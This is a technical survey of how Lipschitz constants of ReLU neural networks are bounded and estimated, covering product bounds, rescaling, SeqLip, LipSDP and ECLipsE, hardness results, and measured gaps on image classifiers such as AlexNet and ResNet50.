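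### Rescaled units

Misalignment, impossible patterns and biases all affect a given network's actual sensitivity. Rescaling can raise the product bound without changing the network's function.

For any positive number α, ReLU(αt) = α ReLU(t). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α therefore multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α undoes the change. Suppose a layer of two ReLUs has the identity matrix before it and after it. Both spectral norms are 1, and so is the product bound. Now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1,000:

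W₁ = diag(1000, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.001, 1).

The first norm has risen to 1,000, but the second is still 1 because the other unit's outgoing weight has not changed. The product bound is now 1,000, although the function is the same. The bound grew because the units were rescaled unevenly. Rescaling both equally would have reduced the second norm to 0.001 and left the bound at 1.

More generally, Kuang and colleagues' Theorem 2.4 shows that the weights of any ReLU network can be changed to make its product bound arbitrarily large without changing the scores it gives to any input. Its Lipschitz constant, margins and adversarial examples also stay the same. The product bound therefore depends on the choice of weights as well as on the function they compute. Scaling up only the last layer, by contrast, changes both the Lipschitz constant and the bound.

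Rescaling also explains the first example in this section. If we start with two identity matrices with ReLUs between them, we can multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and the second's by 0.1, then divide their outgoing weights by the same factors. This gives diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10). The looseness factor of 100 can therefore be attributed to either misalignment or rescaling. Because the sources of error overlap, their sizes can't simply be multiplied together.

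Since rescaling can raise the bound, choosing a better scale can lower it. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained to at least 97% test accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of every hidden unit lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while a semidefinite method called ECLipsE took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. Rescaling achieved just over half of ECLipsE's improvement, but it reduced the bound by a factor of only 1.22. Uneven scaling was therefore a minor problem in this network, although it can be severe in principle.

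The search also works for activations such as tanh, although rescaling the actual weights of a tanh network would change its function. Any activation that acts on each unit separately contributes a diagonal matrix of slopes to the Jacobian. Diagonal matrices commute, so inserting a diagonal scaling matrix on one side of the slopes and its inverse on the other leaves the Jacobian unchanged. The rescaled norms therefore still give a valid bound for the original network.

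In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) construct networks whose Lipschitz constant is provably at most 1, even though the spectral norms of individual layers, and the product of those norms, can exceed 1. This is partly because their formula for the weights includes a positive scale for each unit, which divides the unit's incoming weights and multiplies its outgoing ones. They attribute the looseness of ordinary layerwise bounds to treating the linear layers and the activations separately.

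### All inputs and inputs near the data

A product bound that equals the global Lipschitz constant can still overstate the network's sensitivity near the data. For example, a network with W₁ = diag(10, 1), a layer of ReLUs, and the identity as W₂ has a product bound of 10. This is also its exact global constant, because the network multiplies changes in the first coordinate by 10 where that coordinate is positive. But within a distance of 1 from the point (−1, 1), the first ReLU is off, so the network responds only to the second coordinate and its local Lipschitz constant is 1.

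The same thing happens on a larger scale in deep networks. If an input moves by at most ε, the value entering a first-layer ReLU changes by at most ε times the length of that unit's incoming weight vector. A unit with an input value of −3 and a weight vector of length 2 therefore stays off for every perturbation shorter than 1.5. Luo and colleagues review Fast-Lip, a method that uses such ranges to classify each unit as always on, always off, or possibly switching within a region. Always-off units contribute nothing to the local constant. If no unit can switch, the network is exactly linear in that region, and its local constant equals the spectral norm of a single Jacobian.

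Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimated how much this matters for two image classifiers, AlexNet and GoogleNet. They studied the convolutional layers and measured energy, which is squared length, so their figures are squares of Lipschitz constants. Their upper bound, which is generally tighter than a product over layers, was roughly 1,000 times the largest local value they could find. That value was roughly 1,000 times the ratio they observed between pairs of real ImageNet photographs. For the Lipschitz constants themselves, each gap is a factor of about 30.

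The second of these gaps is weak evidence about adversarial examples, because two different photographs are usually far apart and the straight line between them is unlikely to follow the network's most sensitive direction. A network can map distant photographs to fairly similar outputs and still react strongly to a tiny, well-chosen change in either one.

The largest Jacobian norm over the whole input space can also be close to the largest over the data. In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional classifier, the maximum over the input square and the maximum at the training points differed by only 6%.

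### When the bound is exact

The product bound equals the global constant when every layer stretches the same small change of input by its maximum amount. In Scaman and Virmaux's formulation, each activation layer must map the leading left singular vector of one weight matrix onto the leading right singular vector of the next. With ReLUs, the two vectors must agree up to sign, and a single input must turn on every unit that carries the change, in all layers at once. If a matrix stretches several directions by the same maximum amount, any of them can serve as the leading direction.

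A small network that meets the condition uses the matrix

W = [[1.8, 2.4], [2.4, 3.2]]

in two successive layers, with ReLUs between them and no biases. The matrix has spectral norm 5 and stretches the direction (0.6, 0.8) most, without turning it. The input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (3, 4) and then (15, 20), which has length 25. Both ReLUs stay on, and the product bound of 25 is exact.

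Kuang and colleagues show that for a single layer with a typical square weight matrix followed by an activation, the spectral norm is the exact Lipschitz constant, because some input brings every unit to its steepest slope at the same time. The product bound becomes loose when a second weight matrix is added.

They also show that when the layers of a deep network with no activations multiply out to the identity, the product bound equals the true constant, 1, exactly when every weight matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Such matrices stretch all directions equally, so every direction is a leading one and the layers cannot be misaligned. With ReLUs, the bound can be loose even if every matrix is orthogonal. If W₁ is the identity, W₂ is its negative, and a ReLU follows each, the product bound is 1, but the output is zero for every input, so the true constant is 0.

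## Tighter upper bounds and what they recover

Few trained networks meet the conditions under which the product bound is exact, and tightening it requires more than the spectral norms. For a ReLU network, the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over all the activation patterns that inputs can produce. There are finitely many patterns, but usually far too many to check. Practical methods instead compute upper bounds using more information about the weights and activations, and each bound removes only some sources of looseness.

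### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux's NP-hardness proof uses a network with one hidden layer that simply adds up its units:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + ⋯ + ReLU(a_n·x).

At any input, the gradient of f is the sum of the vectors a_i whose units are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, inputs can produce every combination of on and off, so the Lipschitz constant is the greatest length that the sum of any subset of a₁, …, a_n can have. The squared length of a subset's sum is a convex quadratic function of the on–off choices, and maximizing such functions over a cube is NP-hard. Networks of this form can encode that problem, so a fast algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants would also solve it.

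For example, take a₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (0, 3) and a₃ = (−2, −2). The longest subset sum is a₁ + a₂ = (3, 3), with length 4.24. The input (1, 1) activates only those two units, so 4.24 is the true constant, while the product bound is 7.14. The number of subsets to compare doubles with each added vector, from eight for three vectors to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

The steepest slope is easier to find when a network has few inputs. With d inputs, n hidden units divide the input space into at most roughly n^d regions, so for a fixed d an algorithm can visit them all in polynomial time. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their result covers networks that add up their units, like the one above. These networks are convex functions, so they are easy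 to minimize, but their steepest slope can still be hard to find.

Depth makes the Lipschitz constant hard to compute even for a network with a single input. A network can fold an interval in half repeatedly, and n folds create 2ⁿ linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such folds to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for deep networks with one input and one output.

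Rough approximations are hard to compute too. Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that for networks with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their theorem applies when distances are measured by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values or by the largest of them. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a later result extends this hardness to every approximation factor and to Euclidean distance. The argument applies a ReLU to the output of a network with one hidden layer and no biases. If the original output is never positive, the new network is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise its Lipschitz constant is positive. Approximating the constant within any factor requires distinguishing these two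 cases, which is itself NP-hard.

These theorems concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods. Jordan and Dimakis used mixed-integer programs, which represent each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, compute an upper bound for each case, and discard any case whose bound is below a slope already found. Both can take exponential time, which limits them to small networks.

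### SeqLip

SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's improved bound, starts by ignoring the question of which patterns inputs can produce. It allows any masks and considers

max ‖W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1‖.

This upper bound on the Lipschitz constant keeps all the information about the directions in which the layers stretch. But a network with 400 hidden units has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of masks, so SeqLip splits the problem into one piece per ReLU layer.

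It first writes each weight matrix as W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, where Σ_k holds the singular values and U_k and V_k hold the left and right singular vectors. A matrix between two rounds of ReLUs contributes the square roots of its singular values to each side. The first and last matrices have ReLUs on only one side and contribute their full singular values to it. With S_k standing for whichever applies, the factor for the k-th round is

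max over D_k of ‖S_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ D_k U_k S_k‖.

The SeqLip bound is the product of these factors. Each maximization involves the masks of only one layer, so a computer can try every mask for layers of up to about 20 units, which have at most roughly one million masks. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check.

But gradient ascent can miss the maximum, in which case the computed number is below the SeqLip bound and possibly below the true constant. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can lower the number further. They obtained 5.45 × 10⁶, compared with a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for the same weights, and described the smaller figure as an approximation to an upper bound.

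With one hidden layer, SeqLip needs no splitting and gives the exact maximum over masks. In deeper networks it accounts for alignment between neighbouring layers, but the splitting loses information. For example, if the identity is added as a third layer to the earlier rescaled pair, diag(1000, 1) and diag(0.001, 1), with ReLUs between the layers, the true constant is still 1 and the product bound is still 1,000. SeqLip gives 31.6 because it assigns only the square root of 0.001 to the first round of ReLUs, so the other square root cannot cancel the rest of the 1,000.

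On the trained five-layer network where SeqLip improved on the product bound by a factor of 1.8, the SeqLip bound was 73. A grid search over the network's two inputs put the true constant near 7, so alignment between neighbouring layers explained only a small part of the product bound's looseness.

### The semidefinite bound

The product bound assumes only that an activation's output cannot change by more than its input. ReLUs are also monotonic, which means that the output never falls when the input rises. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes a simple way to use this, called a loop transformation. Since ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2, a ReLU is the sum of a linear function and a remainder whose slope is at most ½ in size. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives the bound

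½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the product bound is 3.16 and the loop transformation gives 2.08.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, made fuller use of monotonicity. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv_i be the resulting change in what enters hidden unit i, and Δz_i the change in what leaves it. The ratio of Δz_i to Δv_i has to lie between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to

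Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

Each hidden unit satisfies one such inequality. LipSDP gives each inequality a non-negative weight t_i, called a multiplier, and looks for the smallest number ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2 Σ t_i Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i)

for all vectors Δx and Δz, with Δv = W₁Δx. For changes that the network can actually produce, the right-hand side is never negative. The output change ‖W₂Δz‖ is then at most √ρ ‖Δx‖, so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

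Moving everything to one side turns this into a condition on a matrix:

M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The entries are linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve to the global minimum. For a deeper network, the condition uses one larger matrix that contains all the layers.

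For f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the best multipliers are 1 and 2, with ρ = 4. The proof that LipSDP finds is then the identity

4Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² = 2Δz₁(2Δx − Δz₁) + 4Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂) + (2Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δz₂².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of the slope inequalities, and the last two are squares, so the output changes by at most 2|Δx|. No choice of multipliers gives a smaller bound, because turning the first unit on and the second off, though impossible in this network, satisfies both slope inequalities and gives a slope of 2.

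LipSDP therefore improves on the product bound by using monotonicity and by handling the layers' directions together, but it does not account for which slopes can occur at the same time. It also ignores biases, which cancel when one input's values are subtracted from the other's. In the earlier network of 100 units with alternating output weights, LipSDP gives 50 for any biases, while the true constant is 0, 1 or 50 depending on them.

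Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on digit classifiers with five hidden layers. Its bounds were lower than SeqLip's and almost equal to ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. They treated that norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant and concluded that LipSDP nearly matched the constant. For ReLU networks, this does not follow unless some input turns on every unit. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. However, ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖ is a lower bound on LipSDP's result, because slopes of 1 everywhere satisfy all of LipSDP's inequalities. The experiment therefore suggests that slope-based methods could not lower the bounds much further on those networks, but it does not show how close the bounds were to the true constants.

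### An error in the most accurate version

The 2019 paper offers three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for each layer and is the fastest. LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each hidden unit, as described above. LipSDP-Network, which the paper presents as the most accurate version, adds multipliers for pairs of units. The paper justifies these extra multipliers with its Lemma 1, which is false.

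The lemma claims that the slope inequality also holds for the difference between two units:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)[(Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)] ≥ 0.

Suppose the input to one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the input to another rises from −2 to −1. Both inputs rise by 1, but the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. The left-hand side is therefore 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. Equal input changes can produce different output changes, even though the units share an activation function, because the units start from different points on it.

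The mistake can make the final bound wrong. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1),

which has slope 1 between −1 and 1. Set the individual multipliers to zero and the multiplier for the pair to ½. Every entry of the matrix M then vanishes except −ρ, so the condition holds for every positive ρ. LipSDP-Network would thus certify a Lipschitz constant as close to zero as desired for a function whose constant is 1. The certificate would be correct if the two biases were equal, since f would then be zero everywhere.

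Restricting T to diagonal matrices removes the problem, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) defines LipSDP that way. But Luo and colleagues still use the faulty lemma to define the permitted multipliers in their 2026 review. The problem does not affect LipSDP-Layer or LipSDP-Neuron, the versions that Fazlyab and colleagues compared with SeqLip.

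### Scaling to larger networks

The time needed to solve semidefinite programs grows quickly with network size. With one hidden layer of 500 units, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a nine-core machine. With 3,000 units, six times as many, it took 735 seconds, about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds at the larger size, only about a third less time.

Fazlyab and colleagues handled deeper networks by splitting them into blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the results. With blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each. But misalignment between blocks still inflates the result, because this method multiplies block bounds just as the product bound multiplies layer norms.

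ECLipsE, which dates from 2024, avoids most of this loss by passing a matrix from layer to layer instead of a single number. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the recursion as

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k, starting from M₁ = I,

where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer k. If an input change Δx causes a change Δz after k layers, then ΔzᵀM_{k+1}Δz ≤ ‖Δx‖². The matrix M_{k+1} thus confines Δz to an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the network may have stretched a lot and short in the others. After the last layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of ‖W_K M_K⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖.

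ECLipsE chooses the multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer. Its memory use does not grow with depth, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* points out, whereas LipSDP's matrix grows with every layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) develops a similar layer-by-layer recursion that also handles convolutions and pooling.

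A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite programs. It gives every unit in a layer the same multiplier, 1/‖W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖. Its bound is never worse than the product bound, but one multiplier per layer works poorly when units have very different scales. For the earlier pair diag(1000, 1) and diag(0.001, 1), whose true constant is 1, ECLipsE-Fast lowers the bound only from 1,000 to 707.

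Syed and Hu derived several other formulas for the multipliers. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, uses the sum of the absolute values in each row of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ, so each unit gets its own multiplier. For the pair above, it gives exactly 1. The gains were smaller on trained networks. For four digit classifiers with layers of 100 to 400 units, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.8 and 19.9, and the best of the new formulas lowered them by 3% to 8%. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-GC lowered the bound from 74.6 to 67.6 and ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast. But on the digit classifier with 400 units per layer, it gave 21.4, compared with 19.9 for ECLipsE-Fast. Syed and Hu recommend computing all the bounds and keeping the smallest, which is valid because each is an upper bound.

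### How much of the gain is rescaling

Kuang and colleagues' rescaling test helps separate two parts of the semidefinite methods' advantage. On their digit classifier with two hidden layers, the best rescaling lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94, and ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88.

Rescaling accounts for 54% of ECLipsE's improvement if the bounds are compared by subtraction. Ratios are a more natural measure for a product, and on a logarithmic scale rescaling accounts for 49%. ECLipsE's result was lower than the rescaled bound by a factor of 1.23, and rescaling had already lowered the original bound by about the same factor.

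LipSDP-Neuron is at least as tight as the product bound after the best possible rescaling. Syed and Hu show that one choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound, so LipSDP's minimum cannot be higher than that bound. Kuang and colleagues add that rescaling the units changes which multipliers are best but not the minimum.

In a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron can improve on the best rescaled product of spectral norms by at most a factor of 2. The condition M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 requires that W₂ᵀW₂ ⪯ 2T and that ½W₁ᵀTW₁ ⪯ ρI. If we multiply each unit's incoming weights by √t_i and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, these requirements mean that the second layer has a norm of at most √2 and the first layer a norm of at most √(2ρ). Their product is at most 2√ρ, which is twice the LipSDP bound. Applying the same argument to each layer of a deeper network gives a factor of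 at most 2 for each round of ReLUs, so the limit for Kuang and colleagues' classifier is 4.

The table compares the bounds on small networks whose true constants are known. The values follow directly from the definitions.

| Network | Product bound | Best rescaling | SeqLip | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) | 3.16 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of three units with weights (3, 0), (0, 3), (−2, −2) | 7.14 | 7.07 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
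| diag(1000, 1), diag(0.001, 1), identity, with ReLUs between | 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 units with alternating output weights | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 to 50, depending on biases |
| ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x)) | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 0 |

Rescaling accounts for all of LipSDP's improvement in the third network and none of it in the fourth, so the even split in Kuang and colleagues' test need not hold for other networks. They report that in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, the difference between the rescaled product bound and the semidefinite bounds nearly disappears. Rescaling has more to correct when a network's units have badly matched scales.

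Rescaling took about a ninth as long as ECLipsE, but a different solver or a looser tolerance could change that ratio considerably. Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE with a general-purpose solver at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, allowing up to 200,000 iterations per problem.

Rescaling is only one way to write the same function with different weights. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several bounds on networks that approximate x² and have known Lipschitz constants. These networks repeat a building block that can be written with ReLUs in more than one way. The best bound was exact for one version of the block, but for another it grew linearly and all the others grew exponentially.

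### Bringing back the biases

In the last two rows of the table, even LipSDP's bound can be far from the true constant. A tighter bound has to account for which units can be active together, which depends on the biases and on the values that reach each layer.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this information by considering only a small region of inputs. It allows a different range of slopes for each unit, so a unit that cannot switch on or off within the region gets a fixed slope of 1 or 0. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) on the interval from 2 to 3, both units are always on, so their slopes cancel and the local bound is 0. LipSDP's global bound for the same function is 1. As the region shrinks, the method's bounds approach the exact norm of the Jacobian.

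Enlarging the region weakens a local bound. The estimated ranges of the units' values widen, so more units appear able to switch, and more slopes must again be allowed the full range from 0 to 1. Kuang and colleagues note that the ranges become uninformative when the region is large. Local bounds therefore work well for certifying a prediction against small perturbations, but they do not give a tight global constant.

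A method for bounding the global constant can track both inputs instead of only their difference, so that the biases no longer cancel. Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published a two-copy linear fractional method in October 2026. Kuang and colleagues describe it as an exponential-time algorithm based on a semidefinite program and intended to reduce some of the looseness caused by dead units, biases and poorly scaled weights. The added accuracy requires the exponential running time that LipSDP was designed to avoid.

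## Measured gaps on trained networks

A tighter upper bound shows that the old one was loose, but it may still be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Researchers therefore also compute lower bounds by searching for inputs where a trained network has a steep slope. The product bound exceeds the steepest slopes found by factors ranging from less than 3 in a small classifier to about 10⁴⁰ in ResNet50.

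### Estimating sensitivity from below

The simplest estimate of the Lipschitz constant takes two inputs x and y and computes ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖. The constant is at least this large for every pair, so the largest ratio in any collection of pairs is a lower bound. This bound can be loose when the inputs are far apart, because the ratio averages the slopes along the line between them. For example, suppose a function of one variable alternates between slopes of 10 and −10 every 0.01. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, but its values never differ by more than 0.1, so two inputs at a distance of 1 give a ratio of at most 0.1.

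The spectral norm of the Jacobian at a data point measures the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, rather than an average over directions. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, so a small enough step in that direction changes the output by the norm times the step's length. Stopping power iteration early can only underestimate the norm, so the result is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

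Khromov and Singh compared both estimates on a fully connected network trained on MNIST1D, a set of artificial 40-number signals generated from templates that resemble digits. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the largest Jacobian norm was 19.39 and the largest ratio between pairs was 8.84.

Another option is to search for steep points away from the data. Scaman and Virmaux point out that this is difficult in a ReLU network because the slope is constant within each linear region, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. They tried simulated annealing, which makes random moves and gradually stops accepting those that lower the slope. On a ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of 5.77, lower than the 10.04 found by checking the data points. A grid search over the plane found 17.1, but a grid is feasible only with a handful of inputs.

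All of these methods can miss the steepest point, so dividing the product bound by the steepest slope found gives only an upper limit on the looseness factor. If the product bound is 1,000 and the steepest slope found is 10, the looseness factor is between 1 and 100. Finding a steeper point would lower the upper limit, and proving a smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant would raise the lower limit. For example, ECLipsE lowered the bound on the digit classifier from 26.78 to 17.88, so the product bound is at least about 1.5 times the true constant.

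*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) shows how much the measured gap depends on the lower estimate. In one experiment with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the product bound was 733, which is 326 times the largest ratio between pairs of test images, 2.25. In another, the product bound was almost the same, 727, but the largest pair ratio was 19.28, so the gap was only 38 times. Bose treats these pair ratios as the actual Lipschitz constant and concludes that even the semidefinite bound is 20 to 50 times too large, but because the ratios are lower estimates, they show only that it could be.

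### AlexNet after 2013

Scaman and Virmaux thought their product bound for AlexNet, 3.62 × 10⁷, was probably well above the true Lipschitz constant. In their conclusion, they left open whether either this bound or the SeqLip figure of 5.45 × 10⁶ was close to the true value. They gave no lower estimate for AlexNet.

In the same year, Zou and colleagues published both kinds of estimate for a version of AlexNet from the MatConvNet library. The estimates cover the network up to the output of its fifth convolutional layer and leave out the three fully connected layers that follow. The norms of the five layers were 0.26, 6.78, 6.54, 13.39 and 16.09, which multiply to 2,511. Their linear program can improve on the plain product when a network also outputs features from its hidden layers. AlexNet does not, so the program returns the plain product.

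This figure is about 14,000 times smaller than Scaman and Virmaux's, for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of either bound:

- **Layers.** The fully connected layers add factors of their own. In the 2013 table, those three layers multiplied the bound by 50.
- **Weights.** The two groups used different trained copies of the network. Scaman and Virmaux gave the same reason for the difference between their product and the 2013 one, which is 46 times smaller.
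- **Input scale.** Zou and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, which makes the first layer's norm small. With values from 0 to 1, that norm would be 67 instead of 0.26, and the product would be about 640,000.
- **Normalization.** The MatConvNet version has no response normalization layers, which the original AlexNet did have.

Both products also use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for AlexNet's overlapping pooling layers, but Avant and Morgansen (2021) proved in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that each layer's constant is exactly 2. Two of these layers come before AlexNet's fifth convolution, so the strict product bound there is four times 2,511, or about 10,000. For the whole network, the bound rises by a factor of eight, from 3.62 × 10⁷ to about 2.9 × 10⁸.

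To estimate the sensitivity from below, Zou and colleagues took 500 random photographs from ImageNet. For each one, they deleted the rows and columns of inactive units, multiplied the remaining matrices, and computed the largest singular value of the product, which is the Jacobian norm at that photograph. The largest of the 500 norms was 1.44. They also compared a million random pairs of photographs, and the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was only 0.00732.

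The product, 2,511, is about 1,700 times the largest Jacobian norm, which is about 200 times the largest pair ratio. These factors are correct because the paper's tables and its formula for image pairs use ordinary length. The factor of about 30 cited earlier for each gap is too small. It comes from taking square roots, because the paper's introduction describes such figures as ratios of energy, or squared length.

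Zou and colleagues considered 1.44 nearly tight. They supported this by showing that 50 photographs of tench (a fish) had Jacobian norms in the same range as the full sample, and that 50 images of random noise had much smaller ones. Neither test involved searching for inputs where the network is steepest, so the true constant could be well above 1.44. The looseness of the strict bound is therefore at most about 7,000 and may be much less.

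Strictly speaking, Scaman and Virmaux's question is still open after these measurements. Dividing their 3.62 × 10⁷ by 1.44 would not answer it, because the two numbers are for different parts of the network, with different weights.

### Why pairs of images miss the steep directions

Photographs differ in directions largely unrelated to the network's steepest ones. An AlexNet input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, so the overlap between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/393. The difference between two photographs is not random, but nothing makes it line up with the steepest direction at either of them. That direction also varies considerably from one photograph to the next, as Zou and colleagues inferred from the gap between their two estimates.

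The steepness also lasts only a short distance. Another test measured how much the output changed after a step of length h from a photograph in the steepest direction, then divided that change by h. The ratio came close to the Jacobian norm only when h was very small. Over longer distances, ReLUs switch on and off and the slope changes, much as in the zigzag example.

They measured the effect of this switching by removing the ReLUs and repeating the comparison of pairs. The largest ratio for AlexNet rose from 0.00732 to 0.0908, a factor of 12. For GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier, it rose from 0.0484 to 1,100, a factor of about 23,000.

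GoogleNet's product bound was 9.67 × 10¹², which is 2 × 10¹⁴ times its largest pair ratio with the ReLUs in place. If pair ratios underestimate GoogleNet's slopes by as much as they do AlexNet's, that underestimate accounts for about two of the 14 orders of magnitude.

The directions that pairs of inputs miss matter in practice. Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along their steepest directions until AlexNet's classification changed. The Euclidean distances needed were on the order of 1,000, or about 1% of the photograph's own length as a vector. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 2.5 grey levels per pixel value. Most random changes of similar length were less effective.

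### Upper and lower bounds around one image

Avant and Morgansen computed both kinds of bound around individual images. They used a seven-layer digit classifier, an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, and two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and the larger VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights. For each network, they chose one correctly classified image and considered every perturbation up to a given size ε.

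Their upper bound works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Find the ReLUs that no perturbation of size ε can turn on.
2. Delete the matching rows of the layer's matrix, along with any columns for inputs that are certain to be zero.
3. Take the spectral norm of what remains as the layer's local bound.
4. Multiply ε by this bound to get the largest perturbation that can reach the next layer.

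For the lower bounds, they tried random perturbations and gradient ascent on the ratio of output change to input change. Unlike the Jacobian norm, this ratio varies within a linear region once the perturbation has crossed a kink, so gradient ascent can increase it.

Avant and Morgansen found that the local upper bound approached the product bound for large perturbations and was far lower for small ones. The calculation took 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. An earlier version of the method, in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020), took 72 minutes for AlexNet.

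For the chosen digit, the certified radius was 0.052 with the local bound and 0.00051 with the product bound. For the chosen CIFAR-10 image, the radii were 0.0042 and 0.00039. Both radii for each image use the same margin, so the local bound must have been about 100 times smaller than the product bound for the digit and 11 times smaller for the CIFAR-10 image.

This is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search because it proves that the product bound overstates the networks' response to small changes in these two images by at least those factors. The networks could be steeper at other inputs, so the product bound could still be close to their global Lipschitz constants.

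Methods for estimating the global constant worked poorly on networks of this size. LipSDP ran out of memory on everything except the digit classifier, where it estimated 67,000, compared with 72,000 from SeqLip. SeqLip had not finished on VGG-16 after 48 hours. For AlexNet it gave 1.74 × 10⁸, which is 32 times Scaman and Virmaux's own SeqLip figure. Correctly counting the pooling layers explains at most a factor of eight of that difference.

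### How the two bounds move during training

Khromov and Singh tracked the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm during training. For ResNet50, the product bound was about 10²⁷ before training began. From epoch 60 onward, it grew roughly as the epoch number to the power 7.32, while the largest Jacobian norm grew as the epoch number to the power 0.49. Between epochs 60 and 90, the product bound therefore increased about 19-fold and the largest Jacobian norm by about 22%.

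The ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million images, and each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing the Jacobian norm for every image at a single point in training would take almost as much compute as the whole training run, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 images. They compared samples of that size with the full set for ResNet18, and the maximum norm in the samples averaged 249, about 11% below the maximum for the full set.

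Sampling error is therefore negligible next to a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, but there could still be much steeper points away from the training images. Khromov and Singh looked for them in several ways:

- **Blended images.** They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms in ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs. The blends had higher norms than ordinary images, but by less than a factor of 2.
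- **Adversarial images.** In six small convolutional networks, they altered the CIFAR-10 training images with an attack that could move each one by up to 0.5. The largest Jacobian norm rose by up to 4.5% in three networks and fell by up to 6% in the others.
- **Noisy inputs.** Adding random noise to MNIST1D signals made little difference.

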